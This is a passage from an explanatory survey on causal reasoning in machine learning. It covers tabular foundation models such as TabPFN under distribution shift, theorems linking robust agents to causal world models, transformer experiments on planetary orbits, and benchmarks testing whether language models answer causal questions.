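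Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *When Shifts Happen*, take the idea of hidden variables further. Suppose that family wealth affects both education and health, is not recorded in the table, and is distributed differently in the new domain. The relation between education and health will then change too, even if education does improve health. Car ownership may be neither a cause nor an effect of health, but it gives information about wealth, so including it makes the relation between the features and the target more stable. In experiments with Nastl and Hardt's feature lists, the accuracy of boosted trees fell by 11 points with the causal features, from 81.2% in-domain to 69.9% out-of-domain, and by eight points with all features, from 85.2% to 77.0%. IRM with all features reached only 64.9% out-of-domain.

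The original advice may still be right for some tables. Nastl and Hardt name two candidates from earlier research: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside the hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system. They say it is up to advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets where those methods succeed.

### TabPFN: pretraining on invented causal models

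Causal knowledge can also enter through the training data. Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues did this with TabPFN, a neural network that learns to make predictions from tables by training on artificial ones. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *TabPFN* how its second version works. A program draws a random structural causal model, in which each equation may be a small neural network or a decision tree. It runs the equations with fresh noise for every row to produce a table, then hides the target in some rows. The network, a transformer (the architecture behind language models), receives the complete rows and assigns probabilities to the hidden values. Training minimises −log q(y | x, D), where D is the set of complete rows, x is a row with a hidden target, and q is the probability the network gives to the correct value y. The developers used about 130 million such tables.

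After this, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a whole labelled table and some new rows, and TabPFN returns predictions without any further training. What it has learned to approximate is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ψ) p(ψ | D) dψ,

an average over all the causal models ψ that the program might have drawn, each weighted by its probability given the table. Doing this exactly would mean considering every possible causal model afresh for each new table. TabPFN has done most of the work in advance.

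This use of causality is very different from choosing columns. Helli and colleagues describe the program as picking the features and the target at random from the graph, so the target is sometimes a cause of the features and sometimes an effect. TabPFN is therefore not trained to avoid anti-causal columns, such as blood pressure in the diabetes task. Instead, the causal models give it an inductive bias about what real tables tend to look like.

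TabPFN has been very successful as a predictor. The first version handled 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3*, from May 2026, handles up to a million, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). The developers' own report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), states that models of this type have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. The developers released *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) in September.

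Whether this success carries over to new domains depends on the shift. Zhang and colleagues tested the second version of TabPFN on two engineering datasets after resampling the test rows, so that some kinds of row became more common while the relation between features and target stayed the same. On noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, TabPFN had a mean squared error of 3.1 under one such shift and 1.7 under another, compared with 11.6 and 3.6 for boosted trees. But this kind of shift is the easiest for a good all-purpose predictor, for the reason Nastl and Hardt gave.

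Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three TableShift tasks. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Scores generally fell by 0.003 to 0.060 in the new domain. The largest drops came when the models had to predict high lead levels in children from households at a different level of poverty. Models that did better in-domain also tended to do better out-of-domain, as Miller and colleagues had found for images. Loza and colleagues conclude that these models are not inherently robust to shift. They also report that pretraining on real tables gives no protection, but that comparison is unreliable because they count TabPFN among the models pretrained on real data, although its main versions learned from synthetic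 tables.

### Causal models that change over time

The standard training program uses one fixed causal model per table, so TabPFN's training never includes a domain shift. In their drift-resilient version, Helli and colleagues label each row with a time period and let a few of the causal links grow stronger or weaker from one period to the next. A second random causal model, which takes the time as its input, determines how much each of these links changes. Because one model controls them all, several links can shift together, as they might after a new policy or an equipment upgrade. During training, the network learns to predict the later periods from the earlier ones. The training data therefore follow the hypothesis of Schölkopf and colleagues that a shift changes only a few mechanisms.

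Helli and colleagues tested the new model on eight synthetic and ten real datasets. On the synthetic datasets, its out-of-domain accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 66.5% for the strongest alternative. In one example, two groups of points moved towards and through each other over time. The new model moved the boundary between them along with the trend, while ordinary TabPFN tended to leave it in place. On the real datasets, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.6%, but the ranking score rose only from 0.820 to 0.822, which is well within the variation between training runs. The model's predicted probabilities were more reliable, however. Helli and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on real data partly to weaker shifts and partly to changes too complex to extrapolate. The approach works when the future continues a trend visible in the past, so a sudden event such as a pandemic would give it nothing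 to extrapolate from.

### Whether these models can tell cause from effect

TabPFN learns from causal models, but its task is only to predict a column. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) tests whether the network also encodes the causal graph. The researchers froze TabPFN's weights and trained a separate decoder to read the graph's arrows from its internal activity. The decoder beat several traditional causal discovery algorithms and came close to a network built for the purpose. It worked best on the middle layers. It did worse when the researchers replaced TabPFN's weights with random ones, so the information comes partly from pretraining. But the decoder became less precise as the number of columns grew from five to 20, and its design mattered about as much as TabPFN did. The test tables also included experimental data, with labels showing which variables someone had set.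 The experiment does not show that TabPFN uses the arrows when it makes an ordinary prediction.

Several causal graphs can fit the same observations equally well, as in the example of storks and the birth rate, and no amount of pretraining changes this. In *TabCausal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network specifically to output causal graphs. On simulated tables with realistic variable names, an older search algorithm scored higher than their network when the tables contained only observations, but the network came first once the tables included interventions.

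A more practical question is how much a treatment changes an outcome. This also requires generalising across domains, because the data come from a domain where people chose the treatment or a doctor prescribed it, and the answer describes one where somebody assigns it. Standard statistical methods need predictions of who receives the treatment and how people fare with and without it, and one approach is to make those predictions with TabPFN. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, simulated data with a known effect and complicated relations between the variables. With 1,200 rows, the estimates were off on average by 6% using TabPFN, 12% using the best conventional combination of models and 30% using simple regression. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 93%, 69% and 5% of runs, respectively.

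Those figures come from cross-fitting, in which the prediction for each row comes from a model that has not seen that row. Without cross-fitting, and with only 200 rows, TabPFN partly memorised who had received the treatment, and its confidence intervals became far too narrow. Weckstein and colleagues also made sure that the data included every variable that affected both treatment and outcome, which a real study can't guarantee.

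The other approach is to train a network to estimate effects directly. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes three such networks. In training, each receives a table of ordinary observations from a random causal model, as TabPFN does. But it has to predict a quantity from an altered copy of that model, in which a fixed value, T = t, replaces the equation for the treatment T. The network thus learns to predict the results of an intervention from observations.

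Stith and colleagues compared the three with conventional methods on simulated outcomes based on a well-known study of job training. They used two groups, of 16,177 and 2,675 people. The table shows the error in each estimate of the average effect, as a share of the true effect.

| Method | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 s |
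| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 s |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 s |
| Separate tuned models for treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% | 1,803 s |
| Weighting people by how likely they were to be treated | 15% | 8% | not reported |

CausalPFN matches good conventional methods and takes a hundredth of the time of the tuned models. Those models take half an hour, but nearly all of that is tuning time that Stith and colleagues chose. The other two networks missed most of the effect, with estimates close to zero in both groups.

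CausalPFN and Do-PFN differ partly in the causal models they were trained on. CausalPFN was trained only on models in which the table includes everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and the benchmark satisfies this condition by construction. Do-PFN's training included hidden common causes, so that it would report more uncertainty when the data do not determine the effect. CausalPFN's developers proved that, as a table grows, its estimate approaches the true effect if and only if observations are enough to determine that effect within the class of models it was trained on. An analyst who uses CausalPFN therefore still assumes that no common cause is missing from the table. This assumption is easier to overlook because it is built into the training data, and no test on the table can confirm it.

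Experiments can narrow the possibilities, even when they are on a variable other than the one of interest. Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER-FM*, trained a network that accepts several tables from the same system, each with a record of which variables, if any, the experimenter set. In one test, adding 64 rows from an experiment on a third variable to 256 rows of observations sharpened the prediction of the treatment's effect more than adding 64 further observations did. They also proved that, for an ideal predictor, such data never increase the average error over the causal models it trained on. In some systems, though, no amount of data from the experiment on the third variable can determine the effect, and doing so requires an experiment on the treatment itself or further assumptions.

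## Whether good predictions require a model of the mechanism: two theorems and a planetary-orbit experiment

TabPFN predicts well, but it may not use the causal arrows that a decoder can find inside it, which raises the question of whether a system can generalise across domains without a causal model. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind show that a system must have a causal model if it succeeds under a wide enough range of changes or goals. An experiment on planetary orbits seems to suggest the opposite, because a network predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly without any sign of having learned the law of gravity.

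### Reading a causal model off an agent's decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes with enough distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that turns observations into a decision in order to get a high score, or utility U. An image classifier qualifies, with the label as its decision and a low loss as a high utility. The rule that turns observations into decisions is the agent's policy, and its regret δ is the expected utility it misses by not deciding optimally:

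δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy].

The theorem requires the agent to have low regret under every local intervention. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing it at some value, adding a constant to it, or swapping true and false. The agent must also have low regret under mixtures, in which one of several interventions happens with known probabilities. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

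To see how an agent's choices reveal the model, take a switch, a lamp, and an agent that scores one point for guessing correctly whether the lamp is on. An experimenter turns the switch on with probability q, and otherwise removes the bulb. The agent knows q but cannot see the lamp. If p is the probability that turning the switch on lights the lamp, then the lamp is on with probability qp, and the best guess changes from "off" to "on" when

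qp = 1/2.

An agent that changes its guess at q = 0.625 is therefore acting as if p = 0.8. Next, the experimenter turns the switch off with probability q, and otherwise connects the lamp to a battery. If p′ is the probability that the lamp is on when the switch is off, the best guess changes when q(1 − p′) = 1/2, so a change at q = 0.556 gives p′ = 0.1. Since 0.8 and 0.1 differ, the switch affects the lamp. An agent with the wrong p would change its guess at the wrong q and lose points whenever q was between that value and the correct one, so an agent with low regret must have a p close to the true one.

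Richens and Everitt use the same kind of switching point in the general proof. They work out how each variable responds when an experimenter fixes all the others, and they count one variable as a direct cause of another if changing it alone changes the other's probabilities. This recovers every variable that influences the utility, including some that the agent never observes. It fails only in finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. When regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the method may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out low-regret decisions.

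The theorem limits what methods like IRM can guarantee. Low regret under all local interventions would show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Data from a single domain usually cannot show this, as with the storks and the birth rate, so no algorithm can guarantee such low regret from those data without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt conclude that transfer to new domains involves a hidden causal discovery problem.

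The conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on all the environment's variables, and its decision must not affect any variable that determines its utility. The second condition excludes most robots and game players. However, a later paper, cited in the overview *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the result to agents whose decisions do affect those variables.

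### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is its number of sub-goals. In this theorem δ is a failure rate, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

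Someone who can only ask such an agent what it would do can then compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent must take action a in state s a total of n times. It chooses whether to aim for s′ to follow at most r times or more than r times, and its actions reveal the choice. If the probability P that s′ follows is 0.3 and n is 100, a good agent aims for "more than r" when r is well below 30 and "at most r" when r is well above it. The value of r at which the agent switches, divided by n, is roughly P.

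For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with a 10% failure rate, the error bound is 0.75 at depth 2, which is useless, but it falls to 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent with a 90% failure rate must encode the probability to within 0.07 if that rate holds up to depth 1,001. The bound guarantees little for rare events. For P = 0.001, depth 101 and a 10% failure rate, it is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may contain almost no information about such events.

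Richens and colleagues proved that an agent needs no model for goals it must achieve with its next step. It can choose optimally if it knows which action is most likely to work, even if it doesn't know the exact probability.

The model in this second theorem is also weaker than a full causal model. If two variables change together at every step, an agent can plan with the transition probabilities without knowing which variable affects the other, but it would need to know this to cope with an intervention on one of them. Richens and colleagues infer that generalising to new domains requires strictly more knowledge than generalising to new goals.

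### Whether trained systems meet the conditions

Neither theorem shows that any existing system meets its conditions. A real agent will fail completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate is 100% and the error bound guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and the average error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This suggests that the result can hold even when its assumptions are partly violated, at least in a very small environment. The agents could see the environment's full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot, and shows that success on a narrower set of goals is enough.

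The theorems also concern what information the policy contains, which an agent need not use to plan. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examined systems that learn an internal simulator of their environment, including DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. When these two learned from camera images, they could earn high rewards even though their simulators became inaccurate within a few steps. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's other components and planned with its simulator alone, the reward dropped sharply on the pendulum task and on a similar one, balancing a pole on a cart.

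These systems do not contradict the theorem, because each was trained for a single task and the theorem applies only to systems that succeed at many goals. Some knowledge of the dynamics may also be in the parts that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed. But a high score on one task is poor evidence that a system's internal simulator is accurate.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for the model behind good predictions in a case where physicists know the answer. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r,

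F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

and this law also applies to problems other than orbits.

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, making each position a pair of symbols, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the last position.

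To find out what the network had learned, they used a test they call an inductive-bias probe. It rests on the idea that a learner's assumptions show in how it extrapolates from a few examples. The tester first proposes a state that should determine everything relevant, such as the position on a game board. The tester then invents a small dataset in which the answer depends only on that state, for instance by tossing a coin for each board position, and fine-tunes a copy of the network on it. After repeating this with many invented datasets, the tester checks the networks' answers on new inputs for two properties:

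respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that had learned the state should score highly on both. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the test compares degrees of similarity instead of exact matches. After Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 such datasets, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

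They then fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. Given 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the predicted strength of the force. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's law, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A simple method that looked up the most similar known states recovered the law from all five samples.

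A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so a network that sees only positions can hardly infer the mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the search still returned an incorrect law, F ∝ m₁/exp(r).

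The formulas have attracted more attention than they deserve, because symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers. The strange results are good evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but not good evidence that the network computes the cosine of a mass. The comparison with the look-up method is also uneven, because that method received the true masses and velocities, while the transformer had to infer the state from positions.

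Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller version of the test to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The masses within one system are constant, so the force times the squared distance is constant too. The predictions were mostly poor. The formulas that fitted them were simpler than those that fitted the transformer's predictions, but they were not Newton's law. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force, so the models had to recognise the problem as well as know the law. All three models date from 2025, and the result may not hold for the much stronger models of December 2026.

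A further test, using the board game Othello, suggests that such networks instead learn which moves are legal next, which is all they need to predict a legal move. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned these networks to draw the board, the networks often got pieces wrong but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. They also tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves.

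The Othello results also raise a doubt about the probe. On its two measures, a transformer trained on Othello did no better than one with random initial weights, and it was clearly worse at distinguishing boards. But when both were fine-tuned to judge which player had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the randomly initialised one 75.4%, so the first had learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Among the trained networks, though, Vafa and colleagues found that those with better probe scores also did better on such new tasks.

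### Which biases lead to Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. Each of the 7,000 bins started with a random internal code, so the network had no information at first about which bins were close together in space. Even after training, a circular orbit represented in these codes broke up into four blurry clusters. A network that cannot represent distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on them.

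Liu and colleagues made three changes and tested them on a simpler set of orbits. They gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby positions had nearby values. With this change, small errors grew over long forecasts until the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from errors. With the noise tuned well, the network predicted more accurately than networks that used bins.

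Even then, the network did not learn forces until they also restricted it to the last two positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws give

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² · GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star, and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the current motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that sees only two positions has little choice but to compute this pull. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the past and follow it onwards. Liu and colleagues checked for both solutions by measuring how well a linear readout of the network's internal activity matched each quantity, where 1 is a perfect match.

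| Positions visible to the network | Match with force | Match with the shape of the ellipse | Error in long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

The Keplerian network predicted better because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the number of positions by forecast accuracy would therefore reject the Newtonian network, just as one who chose by accuracy on the training domains would reject the colour-blind network in Colored MNIST. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation.

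Their orbits were also easier to predict because every star had the same mass, whereas star masses varied tenfold in the data of Vafa and colleagues. A network cannot infer the star's mass from two positions, because it needs at least three to measure the planet's acceleration. A network restricted to two positions would therefore not solve the original task.

Other researchers have built in more physics. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its structure did recover the law of gravity from orbits. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the next-position training but added further tasks and structure. Training the network to report a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved its forecasts, even though the network does not use that output when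 forecasting. In a separate test on images of pendulums and springs, the system learned mechanical equations and generated the motion from them. Over 20 simulated seconds, the typical error in a simple pendulum's angle fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. However, Christou and colleagues warn that reading out a physical quantity more accurately does not necessarily make long forecasts more reliable.

Networks that predict equally well can also differ in their internal organisation. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Both predicted random walks on a grid equally well, but only the transformers represented the walker's coordinates in a separate, explicit stage.

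### Success under many changes and accuracy on one kind of data

The theorems are consistent with the orbit experiment. Vafa and colleagues trained their network to predict undisturbed orbits, and an ellipse predicts these as well as a law of force does. Richens and Everitt require success after interventions. If the star's mass suddenly doubled, the old ellipse would no longer describe the planet's path, but Newton's equation would still give the right answer with the new mass. A network that doesn't know how mass affects motion must therefore fail under some intervention, however accurate it is on ordinary orbits.

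Part of the apparent disagreement comes from two meanings of "world model". For Richens and colleagues, it is an accurate estimate of what happens next after each action. The orbit network nearly meets this definition because it predicts the next position extremely well, although it takes no actions. Vafa and colleagues test whether the network applies the underlying state to new questions, such as the size of a force. A system could contain all the information the theorems require and still fail Vafa's test, because the theorems guarantee only that somebody could extract that information from the system's choices. This is less of a problem when a system writes out its model, as language models do when they state the rules of an unfamiliar game as a program, because a person can then read and test it.

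The experiment also does not set a limit on what networks can learn. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains that the team asked of the step from prediction to understanding only "have they done it so far?", not whether AI systems are capable of it. Liu and colleagues have since shown that a standard transformer can represent forces when its inputs leave it no easier way to make its predictions. They speculate that only a Newtonian network would predict orbits unlike any in its training data well. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives a reason to expect this, but a linear readout of forces cannot confirm it. The direct test would be to change the star's mass or push the planet off course, and compare the two networks' forecasts.

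## Asking language models causal questions

Researchers can ask a language model causal questions in plain words, which they could not do with the orbit network, but the answers are hard to interpret. By the theorems in the previous section, success under enough interventions would require a causal model, but a correct written answer can also come from a remembered sentence or a pattern in how the test was written.

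### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. For two kidney-stone treatments, A and B, they might be:

- Association: how often did patients who received A recover? This is P(recovery | A), and medical records are enough to answer it.
- Intervention: how often would patients recover if doctors gave everybody A? This is P(recovery | do(A)).
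- Counterfactual: a certain patient received B and did not recover. Would that patient have recovered with A?

A well-known medical comparison from 1986 shows how far apart the answers to the first two can be.

| | Recovered with A | Recovered with B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

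B looks better overall, yet A did better on small stones and on large ones. The reason for this reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, is that doctors mostly gave A to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat. To estimate the effect of the treatment itself, we take the recovery rate for each stone size and weight it by how common that size is among all patients:

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Y | T = t, Z = z) · P(Z = z).

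Here Y is recovery, T is the treatment and Z is the stone size. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones, so the adjusted recovery rate is 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73 ≈ 83% for treatment A and 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69 ≈ 78% for treatment B.

This adjustment formula is correct only if stone size accounts for everything that affects both the choice of treatment and recovery. Adjusting for a variable that the treatment changes, such as pain a week later, could remove part of the effect. The numbers look the same whether a variable affects the treatment or is affected by it, so the analyst needs a causal graph to know which variables to adjust for.

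The counterfactual question is harder still, because everything else about the patient has to stay the same. If a randomly chosen patient fails to recover with B, the adjusted rates are compatible with any chance from 24% to 100% that the same patient would have recovered with A. The exact chance depends on how many of the patients who would recover with A would also recover with B, and no patient's record contains both outcomes.

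### Causal parrots, CLadder and Corr2Cause

Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, asked models which of two named variables, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. The models had only the names, yet they did better than causal discovery algorithms that used measurements. GPT-4 chose the right direction about 97% of the time. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, concluded that such models could answer questions from existing causal knowledge but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

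*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives a sceptical explanation of results like these. Many web pages mention that it gets colder as one climbs. A language model can give the right answer just by learning which words go together in such sentences. It would then be unable to work out an effect that nobody had written about. This is a reason to doubt that the model will cope with a new domain, but it doesn't count against using one as a reference work, since people also learn most causal facts by reading.

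Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two tests in 2023 on which recall should not help. In CLadder, according to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program generates a causal graph of yes-or-no variables with probabilities, turns it into a short story with a question, and computes the answer. The questions cover all three levels, and some versions use invented words or contradict common sense. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, which has more than 200,000 items. Each item lists which variables are correlated, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows.

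Suppose that A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and that no other variables are involved. If C caused both A and B, or if A affected B through C, then A and B would normally be correlated too. So A and B must both be causes of C. A correlation between two variables alone would not be enough to infer causation, as with the storks and the birth rate.

Early models did badly on both tests. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% and GPT-4 71.0% on freshly generated CLadder questions, where guessing gives 50%. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that models without special training scored close to random guessing on Corr2Cause. Fine-tuning raised RoBERTa-Large, a small language model, to an F1 score of 95%, which requires finding most of the valid claims and raising few false alarms. But *Causal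 Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned in this way fail when the variables are renamed. Renaming does not change the logic, so these models had not learned the rules of causal discovery in a general form.

### What a high score on CLadder means now

Reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer, do far better. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.0% and OpenAI's o3-mini 92.2% on 100 CLadder questions. Clarke and colleagues measured 94.7% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning on 9,866 questions. GPT-5.5 scored about the same when the stories used invented words (94.1%) or contradicted common sense (95.2%), so it was not just repeating familiar causal facts.

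Clarke and colleagues argue that it may have used patterns left by the program that writes the questions. Many questions ask whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome, and comparing the first two probabilities in the text almost always gives the answer. Making the same comparison with the overall rates in the kidney-stone data would lead to the wrong treatment. In another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affects" or "does not affect". A random forest, a simple statistical model, scored 86.8% after training on features such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and whether it contains certain phrases.

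Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the description of the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When some or all of the probabilities were removed, which makes the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes could also have large effects. GPT-5.2 had always answered one question correctly, but it was wrong almost every time after "hard" was removed from "hard-working". Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models were trained on CLadder data, because copies have been online since 2023.

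This is strong evidence against treating CLadder scores as a measure of causal reasoning, but it does not show that the models cannot reason causally. A capable reasoner can often guess a missing graph from the story and from which probabilities the question lists, and a model that must answer yes or no without the numbers can use common sense. On questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.1% without reasoning and 94.0% with it. Shortcuts like those the random forest found cannot explain GPT-5.5's scores, and the gain from writing out the steps suggests that the model was calculating.

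Clarke and colleagues' other main argument is that success on CLadder does not carry over to *CounterBench*, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). A typical item gives a chain of causes with invented names and asks whether the last event would occur without the first. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 50.3%. I doubt this score measures its ability. Clarke and colleagues' prompt asked for a single word, whereas Chen and colleagues had already raised the much older GPT-4o from 52.8% to 75.8% by prompting it to extract the graph and work through it. Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same reply scores exactly 50%, as GPT-4o mini did on four of the five question types. The basic question also never rules out other causes of the last event. CounterBench also contains surface patterns, since the random forest scored 79.1% on it.

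### Working out causes from text and data

CLadder gives the model the causal graph and the numbers. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder therefore does not test whether a model can judge if the available evidence justifies a causal conclusion. Newer tests leave more of this work to the model.

In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote three multiple-choice questions, one for each level, about each of 4,145 short passages. At their lowest level, the model has to identify a cause that the passage mentions. To keep models from relying on prior knowledge, the team used only pairs of events that three strong models had judged causally unrelated when not shown the passage. The table gives percentage accuracy with no examples in the prompt.

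| | Finding a cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The types of error also changed with the level. When Gemini 3 Flash named the wrong cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant fact from the passage. On counterfactual questions, half of its errors were statements with no basis in the passage. For example, a model told that a heart procedure restores blood flow might add that it halves mortality. People answer 91% of the hardest questions correctly, so the questions are not too ambiguous to answer. The models date from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

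*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve later models a story, a table of data and the tools to analyse it. All twelve recovered the causal graph from the story almost without error, but they differed much more in recognising when the data cannot answer the question. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases erosion, and an unmeasured property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy gives some information about the effect of irrigation on erosion, but not enough to determine the average effect without further assumptions. Claiming an answer in cases like this was the most common reasoning error.

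On a realistic set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra got 96.1% of the yes-or-no decisions right, including decisions to abstain, compared with 78.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some models correctly answered nearly every answerable question but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. All the models were overconfident about their estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, usually because the intervals were in the right place but too narrow.

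*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 questions with no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Half of the score is the share of causal links in an answer that its text clearly supports, and the other half is a mark for covering the important mechanisms and limits. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 59.1%. Among answers scoring below 60, the most common fault was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect, which affected 49% of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Models also reasoned about the real world instead of the hypothetical one, for instance by forgetting the premise halfway through.

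These scores are harder to interpret than the word "illusion" implies. They are essay marks, not percentages of correct answers, and it is unclear how good 64.6% is without marks for essays written by people. GPT-5.4 marked the essays and might have favoured its successor, although its marks correlated well with those given by people (0.83).

### Choosing which experiments to run

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes using evidence from deciding what evidence to collect. In ACED-Query, the agent can request data and experiments, but the question already specifies the effect or decision of interest. On the basic yes-or-no questions, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% in at least one version of the test. On harder tasks, such as finding a treatment that helps without harming a protected group, the best score was 94%.

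In ACED-Repair, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped, and the agent has 15 experiments to find out why. It can adjust about 25 controls with realistic names, but the program assigns their causal roles at random, so the agent can't rely on remembered facts. Some controls improve only the instrument readings, not the output itself, and some observed correlations point in the wrong direction. To pass, the agent must recommend a fix that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and explain the cause.

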